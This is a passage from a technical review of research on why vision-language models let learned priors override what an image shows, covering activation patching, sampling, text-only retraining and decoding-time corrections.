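steering vector = average of (activations for "this" − activations for "most")

Adding the vector at several layers pushes the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes towards the prior. On inputs that the models originally got wrong, adding it produced the visible colour in 90 to 94% of cases. Subtracting it produced the usual colour in only 46 to 57%. Steering worked less often for size, succeeding in 67 to 86% of cases towards the picture and 28 to 52% towards the prior.

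These success rates show that the model could give either answer and that a small change could determine which one it gave. But because the vector is the difference between two questions, adding it may do little more than reword the question inside the model, without changing how the model weighs a picture against a prior.

### One picture, two questions

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the components that determine which of the two answers a model gives. They used 469 of the recoloured images, two of which they later excluded, and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked what colour the object was "here" and what colour it "usually" is. Every model answered the "here" question correctly for at least 86% of the recoloured images. On the "usually" question, accuracy fell from 92–96% with the original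 images to 18–56% with the recoloured ones.

The researchers kept the picture the same and patched activations at the last position from one question's run into the other's. Copying a single head's activations from the "here" run into the "usually" run flipped 27 to 74% of answers, compared with 0 to 2.6% in the opposite direction. They then ablated all the heads whose patched activations had strongly moved the answer towards the run those activations came from. The table shows how often this changed each model's answers.

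| Model | Pictures used, out of 467 | Heads ablated | "Usually" answers changed (%) | "Here" answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these few heads, the models mostly named the visible colour whichever question they were given. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the image by default and from the prior only when a small group of heads brings it in. Some of these heads change where information flows, and others, in later layers, directly raise the score of the answer word.

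A repeat of the experiment with WHOOPS! pictures found mostly the same heads, including all 12 in the largest PaliGemma model. Ablation changed 38 to 59% of "usually" answers and 4 to 14% of "here" answers. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, but the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

But "by default" may be too strong. The researchers found the heads by comparing two questions, which is a good way to find heads that carry out the instruction in "usually". When they kept the question the same and changed the picture, they found a partly different set. Ablating this set changed more "here" answers than "usually" answers in three of the five models, reversing the original asymmetry. In the smaller Qwen model, it changed 40.6% of the "here" answers and 1.4% of the "usually" answers. Visible-colour answers therefore also depend on particular heads,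 although no ablation changed as many of them as the original ablation changed "usually" answers.

The choice of examples also limits the result. The researchers kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 of 467 (16%) for the smaller Qwen model. This excludes every error caused by prior expectations, such as calling a blue strawberry red, so the ablation results cannot explain those errors.

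The restriction may also exaggerate the asymmetry. The smaller Qwen model usually named the visible colour even when asked about the usual one, so its 73 exceptions may have been close calls that were easy to change. Ablating a smaller group of other heads changed at most 19% of "usually" answers in any model, so not just any disturbance would change them. The restriction also does not explain why the models favour the image, because the accuracy of 86% or more was measured on all the pictures.

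### Why the image wins on colour and loses on legs

Five leading models correctly counted the legs in only 2% of the VLMBias animal pictures, while much smaller models had little trouble naming the colour of a blue strawberry. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing questions about the world in general with questions about the picture. A model relies too much on the picture if it says strawberries are usually blue, and too little if it says a five-legged dog has four legs. But results also differ widely between "What color is this strawberry?" and "How many legs does this animal have?", which are both about the picture.

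Most of the difference must come from the tasks rather than the models. The Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters named the visible colour in at least 86% of the recoloured pictures, but Alam found that, before extra training, the same two sizes got none of the altered VLMBias animals right.

One difference is the amount of visual evidence. Changing an object's hue affects every patch that shows it, and the white background leaves nothing else to look at. An extra leg changes only a few patches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each changed patch favours the odd answer by 2 to 1, that the patches are independent evidence, and that the prior favours the usual answer by 999 to 1:

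ten patches: 2¹⁰ / 999 = 1,024 / 999 ≈ 1

three patches: 2³ / 999 = 8 / 999 ≈ 1 / 125

The odd answer becomes as likely as the usual one with ten patches, but is about 125 times less likely with only three. Real patches are not independent, since neighbouring ones show nearly the same thing, but a large area of colour should still outweigh a stronger prior than a thin leg can. The prior is probably also weaker for colour, because fruit changes colour as it ripens, while nearly all healthy dogs have four legs. Counting also requires the model to separate the legs and add them up.

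Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, found that weaker visual evidence does shift a model's choice. They gave six models a picture of a coloured shape and a text that implied a different colour, and made the picture harder by shrinking the shape, partly covering it or adding others. They measured uncertainty by entropy (H), which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers, and compared the two sources:

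relative uncertainty = 2 × (H from text − H from image) / (H from text + H from image)

If the entropy is 0.5 with the text alone and 1.5 with the picture alone, the result is −1, so the text is the clearer source. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this value rose. The models differed in the value at which they were equally likely to follow either source, and the Qwen models followed the picture even when the text was somewhat clearer. The picture conflicted with a supplied text, so these findings apply to stored knowledge only by analogy.

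The results by category in *CounterCount* fit this explanation only loosely. Alzahrani and colleagues report that average accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and other bugs and 82% for housing. A bug's legs are thin but also numerous, so the difference may reflect counting difficulty as much as the size of the parts.

CDH-Bench results suggest some caution about treating colour as easy, because models did almost as badly on its odd attributes as on its odd counts. However, Chen and colleagues also included materials, temperatures and physical states among the attributes, and it is hard to tell from any picture whether foam is dense or airy.

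Larger models seem to follow the question better, whether it asks for the visible colour or the usual one. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' final scores for the two colours on 493 recoloured pictures. The visible colour scored higher 75% of the time in Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion. For InternVL2 the share rose from 58% to 87% between 8 and 26 billion, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%. In tests by Lietzow and colleagues, larger models were also better at giving the usual colour when asked for it. Leading closed models, which are presumably much larger, still make prior-driven errors on CDH-Bench, so size alone does not remove the problem with altered pictures.

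### Inside the errors themselves

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also examined cases in which the model favoured the usual colour over the visible one, which Lietzow and colleagues had excluded. In seven models, a probe of the activations in an early layer identified the visible colour with almost the same confidence whether or not the model went on to favour it. This is good evidence that poor sight did not cause these failures, at least for a large and obvious colour.

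Their explanation of what does go wrong is weaker. They report that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicts a model's success rate, while the strength of its visual information does not. But a model normally chooses the word with the higher score, so the gap predicts success almost by definition.

Their patching test also shows less than it appears to. They ran a model on an image of a blue banana and replaced the activations at every position in one layer with those from an image of a yellow banana. This changed 60 to 84% of the outputs from "blue" to "yellow". The change is unsurprising, because replacing the activations at every position is almost the same as running the remaining layers on the yellow banana image.

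When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations at the last position alone, at most 1% of outputs changed from the visible to the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues found large effects at the same position, but with a different experiment. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped pictures at one layer, and later layers could still read the blue patches directly. Lietzow and colleagues mainly swapped questions, and found their strongest effects in the second half of the model.

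In three models that already named the visible colour on 84 to 88% of held-out pictures, the best steering settings raised that share by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

The internal evidence about prior-driven errors is weaker for counting. Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention from the last position to the altered parts was 35% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, and 20% higher in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This is only a correlation, since clearer pictures could produce both more attention and better answers. Boosting the attention directly helped only slightly, so a lack of attention probably explains only a small part of the errors.

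The largest model in these experiments has 72 billion parameters. All these methods require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers have to study leading closed models through their outputs, for example by sampling many answers to see whether the right one ever appears.

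## Repeated sampling and retraining: whether the right answer was within reach

Anyone can ask a model the same question about a picture several times without access to its activations. Software can take the most probable next word each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw words at random according to their probabilities. Random draws can produce different answers. If the answers usually put a floating chair on the floor but sometimes put it in the air, information about the chair's position may have reached the language decoder.

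Retraining allows a similar inference, as it did for the captions that mentioned absent people. If a model improves while its image encoder stays unchanged, the encoder must already have supplied the information the model needed. Whether the right answers appear through repeated sampling or after retraining, missing visual information cannot be the whole cause of the errors, unless those answers came from luck or from a new habit of choosing strange options.

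### Eight answers to the same question

In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) used both arguments to claim that perception is not the bottleneck. They gave three open models (Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5) the multiple-choice questions about odd pictures from CDH-Bench and sampled eight answers to each question, all with written reasoning.

They measured the results in two ways. The first is pass@k, which *LUMOS* (2026) defines as the chance of seeing at least one right answer among k answers picked from a larger sample. The second, prior-lock@k, is the chance that all k answers are the prior-driven one. If n is the number of answers drawn, c the number that are right, p the number that are prior-driven, and C(n, k) the number of ways to pick k answers from n:

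pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

prior-lock@k = C(p, k) / C(n, k)

For the floating chair, about seven answers in eight were prior-driven and one was right. Prior-lock then falls steadily as k rises:

k = 1: 7 / 8 = 87.5%

k = 2: C(7, 2) / C(8, 2) = 21 / 28 = 75%

k = 4: C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35 / 70 = 50%

k = 8: 0%, because one of the eight answers is right

Across all the questions, sampling eight answers instead of one raised pass@k by 15 to 22 points, depending on the model, and lowered prior-lock@k by 14 to 18 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could already access the correct visual evidence but that their priors suppressed it.

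As with the six-fingered hands, the model sometimes invented support for the ordinary answer in its written reasoning. It usually answered wrongly, writing that the chair was "resting on its legs atop the patterned rug" and that the visual evidence confirmed this. When it answered correctly, which was less common, it wrote that the legs touched neither the rug nor the floor.

### How much of the gain could be guessing

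On a four-option question, random guessing raises the chance of at least one right answer from 25% in one try to about 90% in eight:

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

Blind guessing would therefore produce a gain of 65 points, about three to four times the models' gain. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, excludes purely multiple-choice tests from its pass@k results.

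The models were clearly not guessing on every question, but they may have been guessing on some. Suppose that a model cannot make out the odd detail in 30% of the pictures and always gives the same answer to the rest. If it guessed evenly among the four options on that 30%, pass@k would rise by about 20 points, but prior-lock@k would fall by only 7 or 8, which is too little. A blind model would probably favour the ordinary answer, however. If it chose that option half the time and each of the others one time in six, the changes on the 30% would be:

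rise in pass@k = 0.30 × (76.7 − 16.7) ≈ 18 points

fall in prior-lock@k = 0.30 × (50.0 − 0.4) ≈ 15 points

Both figures are within the ranges Ling and colleagues report. The sampling results are therefore compatible with suppressed evidence, but also with a model that detects nothing odd in nearly a third of the pictures and guesses with a bias towards the ordinary answer.

The answers alone do not settle which it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) notes that no signal computed from a model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Requiring several right answers would help, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) suggests for multiple-choice tests in general. Guessing evenly among the options gives five or more right answers in eight less than 3% of the time. But the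 chair, with one right answer in eight, would fail that test. A better control would be to also draw eight answers about the matched ordinary picture. If "floating in the air" came up just as often for a chair standing on the floor, the right answers would be luck.

Ling and colleagues also retested Qwen3-VL-8B on the 132 counter-commonsense pictures it had got wrong with greedy decoding, 109 of them by choosing the ordinary option. The new prompt told the model to describe exactly what it saw before answering, even if this contradicted common sense. It then got 35 right (26.5%), while random guessing would get 33 right on average. Some of the 35 may be real recoveries, because a model using greedy decoding does not guess at random, but the number alone is not evidence of them.

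### Training on text alone

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B without images, putting written descriptions of odd scenes where the pictures would normally go.

To find facts that the model strongly expected, they asked it questions such as what colour a ripe strawberry is, 30 times per fact and without a picture. If at least 24 of the 30 answers gave the usual value, another language model proposed unusual values. For the strawberry, the procedure selected blue and rejected white, because white strawberries exist. A language model then wrote a scene of 60 to 100 words that showed the odd fact without calling it unusual, and wrote a question to go with it.

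The researchers discarded every question that Qwen3-VL-8B already answered correctly. They sampled several answers from the model to each remaining question. If any was right, they used its reasoning as a training example and paired it with a wrong answer to the same question. If none was right, a much larger model wrote the reasoning. They then trained only the language decoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, in two stages. The first stage trained it to imitate 4,864 correct answers, and the second used 2,966 pairs to train it to prefer the right answer to the prior-driven one.

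Mistakes about these written descriptions are evidence in their own right, because a failure to perceive an image cannot explain them. One scene describes a worn leather American football with a "blue surface showing white laces". In one answer, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned that leather footballs are traditionally brown, suggested that the blue surface might belong to a mug or a tablecloth, and accepted the statement that the ball was brown. This is the same kind of error as the chair resting on the rug. Some other scenes are confusing to read, though, so not every mistake in the collection shows a strong prior.

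The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after training, in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, odd pictures, multiple choice | 54.7 | 67.3 |
| CDH-Bench, odd pictures, yes/no | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| CAIT (reversed roles) | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| VLind-Bench, odd pictures | 75.7 | 86.1 |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 66.8 | 80.4 |
| CDH-Bench, ordinary pictures | 94.2 | 94.0 |
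| VLind-Bench, ordinary pictures | 91.6 | 91.9 |

The share of prior-driven answers on the odd pictures fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. The trained model also did better than the untrained Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, which averaged 71.3%. The researchers relabelled CAIT's options with numbers, which may partly explain why the untrained model starts so much higher here than in the original CAIT study.

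### Trusting the picture or preferring the odd option

Every training scene was odd, so the odd option was the right answer to every multiple-choice training question. It is also the right answer for the odd pictures in the tests. A model could therefore have improved its score on those pictures just by learning to choose the stranger option.

Accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely changed, which rules out the crudest form of this habit, always choosing the odd option. Both pictures in a CDH-Bench pair come with the same options, so a model that did this would have failed nearly all the ordinary pictures.

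They do not rule out a milder lean towards odd answers. In the earlier example of the five-legged dog, the picture favoured the true number of legs by 100 to 1 and the prior favoured four by 999 to 1. Suppose that training weakens the prior to 50 to 1:

five-legged dog: 100 / 50 = 2 to 1 in favour of five

four-legged dog: 100 × 50 = 5,000 to 1 in favour of four

With a weaker prior, the model gets the odd picture right and still gets the ordinary one right. A model that had learned to favour odd options would show the same pattern as one that had learned to rely more on the picture.

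Either way, the picture must have supplied some of the evidence. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both members of a pair, so its accuracies on odd and ordinary pictures could total at most 100%. On CDH-Bench, the tested model's accuracies, averaged over the two question forms, totaled about 148% before training and 162% after. Text-only training cannot have improved the encoder, so the decoder must have been receiving useful information that it had not used. This is better evidence than the eight samples, though it covers only the errors that training corrected. After training, the model still got about a third of the odd pictures in CDH-Bench wrong.

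CAIT showed the largest gain, 17 points, but it has no ordinary pictures, so a tendency to choose odd options could explain more of the rise there. The training questions also closely resembled the tests in format and in the kinds of oddity they covered, although the researchers removed any objects that appeared in the benchmarks. On HallusionBench, which includes altered pictures but was not used to design the training data, accuracy went from 74.8% to 74.6%. If the training had taught a general habit of trusting the picture, accuracy should probably have risen there too.

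The model may also have become better at reasoning in general, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, changed by no more than 0.2 points in the experiment by Ling and colleagues. Text-only training has, however, improved results on image tasks before. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), the improvement remained after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without the picture. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found gains on image tasks that need reasoning but little or none on simple factual ones.

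### Contrastive decoding

Other methods try to weaken the prior while the model is answering, with no training. In contrastive decoding, the model processes the question twice, once with the real picture and once with a version that carries less information, such as a picture covered in noise. The method then favours words that the real picture made more likely:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the real picture − α × score with the degraded picture

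In an invented example with α = 1, a model shown the five-legged dog scores "four" at 5 and "five" at 4. When shown only noise, it scores "four" at 4 and "five" at 1. The new scores are 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 for "four" and 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 for "five", so the answer changes to "five". VLIS, which helped LLaVA explain the WHOOPS! pictures, uses a similar comparison with blank images.

Much of the published success of contrastive decoding had other causes. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined its results on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The method mainly made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on one where it had answered "yes" too often. Instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible worked about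 as well.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. LLaVA-1.5 invented an object in 57.2% of its captions with contrastive decoding, 51.4% with the noise, and 50.0% with plain greedy decoding.

Some versions may still be useful. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how the methods change the scores of objects that are in a picture and objects that are not. Some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made strong corrections but also added more errors. However, all three studies are about invented objects, not overridden ones.

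### Selective prior calibration

In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), who had all worked on CDH-Bench, designed a method for cases where a model's prior overrides the picture. They first asked the benchmark's questions without the pictures to see which option each model preferred. On the multiple-choice questions about odd pictures, 70% of Qwen3-VL-32B's wrong answers and 77% of LLaVA-1.6-34B's were the option the model had preferred without the picture.

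Their method, selective prior calibration, subtracts part of that preference:

corrected score = score with the picture − λ × score without the picture

A small formula sets λ, the strength of the correction, separately for each question. Its inputs include the model's confidence with and without the picture and whether the two sets of scores favour the same option. The method changes the original answer only if the corrected scores put another option clearly ahead. It never receives the matched picture or any label indicating whether a picture is odd.

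The researchers fitted the formula on five pairs from each of CDH-Bench's 14 subcategories, 70 in all, and tested it on the other 230. In multiple choice, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.3% on odd pictures and from 96.5% to 97.0% on ordinary ones. On the odd pictures, the method corrected 21 of Qwen's wrong answers and changed 3 right ones to wrong. LLaVA-1.6-34B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.5% on odd pictures and fell from 91.7% to 91.3% on ordinary ones.

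These corrections are further evidence that the picture had some effect even when the answer was wrong. In nearly all of them, the model had preferred the same wrong option with and without the picture. The right option won only after the subtraction, so the picture must have narrowed the gap between the two. Shuffling the no-picture scores among the options, or taking them from another question, eliminated the multiple-choice gain for Qwen3-VL. However, the method corrected only 21 of Qwen3-VL's roughly 77 errors on the odd pictures. In the other 56, the model may not have seen the detail, or the correction may have been too cautious.

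The yes/no results look better, with Qwen3-VL gaining 22.2 points on odd pictures, but they are less trustworthy. As the examples in the CDH-Bench paper suggested, "no" is the right answer for nearly all the odd pictures (218 of the 230 in this test). Selective prior calibration raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on those 218 by 26.1 points and lowered it on the other 12 by 16.7. The researchers also wrote each question in two ways, naming either the ordinary or the odd answer first. Qwen3-VL gained 37.8 points on odd pictures when the ordinary answer came first but only 4.3 when the odd one did. LLaVA gained 33.0 points with the ordinary answer first and lost 1.7 with the odd one first. Much of the original yes/no gain therefore came from pushing the models towards "no".

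### What ordinary pictures lose

The choice of pictures for fitting the formula matters a great deal. When Chen, Hu and Luo fitted it to odd pictures alone, Qwen3-VL gained 9.6 points on odd multiple-choice pictures, slightly more than before, but lost 58.7 points on ordinary ones. The formula had learned to subtract so much of the prior that the model rejected ordinary answers even when they were right. By the same calculation as for the worked examples in the counting tests, this version would pay off only in a collection where most pictures are odd:

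58.7 / (58.7 + 9.6) ≈ 0.86, or 86% of the pictures

The collapse shows that learning to favour the odd option is a risk. Ling and colleagues avoided it even though they trained only on odd scenes, probably because their model learned from reasoning that cited details of each scene, whereas the calibration formula could only adjust how much of the prior to remove.

Even when the formula is fitted to both kinds of picture, researchers have to choose how much accuracy to give up on ordinary pictures to gain accuracy on odd ones. On yes/no questions, LLaVA gained 23.9 points on odd pictures and lost 4.8 on ordinary ones. When the researchers allowed a larger loss during fitting, the gain rose to 30 points and the loss to more than 9.

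### Whether the comparisons are fair

Ling and colleagues compare their trained model, which scored 80.4%, with five other methods that average between 49% and 52%. The gap is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the other five may well have started from an older and weaker model. Ling and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 66.8% without correction. The table lists the others only as "7B", without naming the base model, but their scores are close to the 50.9% of an uncorrected LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters.

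Chen, Hu and Luo ran every method on the same two base models. The table shows by how many points each method raised or lowered the score on multiple-choice questions, first for odd pictures and then for ordinary ones.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B: odd / ordinary | LLaVA-1.6-34B: odd / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a noisy picture (VCD) | −0.9 / 0.0 | +2.6 / −1.7 |
| Contrast with no picture (NoLan) | +4.8 / −1.7 | +11.7 / −3.5 |
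| Selective prior calibration | +7.8 / +0.4 | +7.0 / −0.4 |

Adding noise to the picture had little effect, perhaps because a noisy picture of a dog still gives the model some of the same evidence as a clear one. Removing the picture isolates the prior better. NoLan repaired more of LLaVA's errors than selective prior calibration did, but it also hurt performance more on ordinary pictures. Its results for Qwen3-VL depend on the baseline. Compared with the same original answers used for the other methods, NoLan gained nothing on odd pictures and lost 4.8 points on ordinary ones.

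Selective prior calibration also had an advantage over NoLan, because the researchers fitted it to 70 pairs from the same benchmark, while NoLan kept its published settings. This does not explain all of the gains. When the researchers left a whole category, such as counting, out of the fitting and then tested on it, both models still gained between 5 and 11 points on odd multiple-choice pictures.

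The method needs a fixed list of options and the model's probability for each. It therefore cannot correct a free-form description that leaves out the fifth leg, and it cannot be used on a closed model that returns only text.
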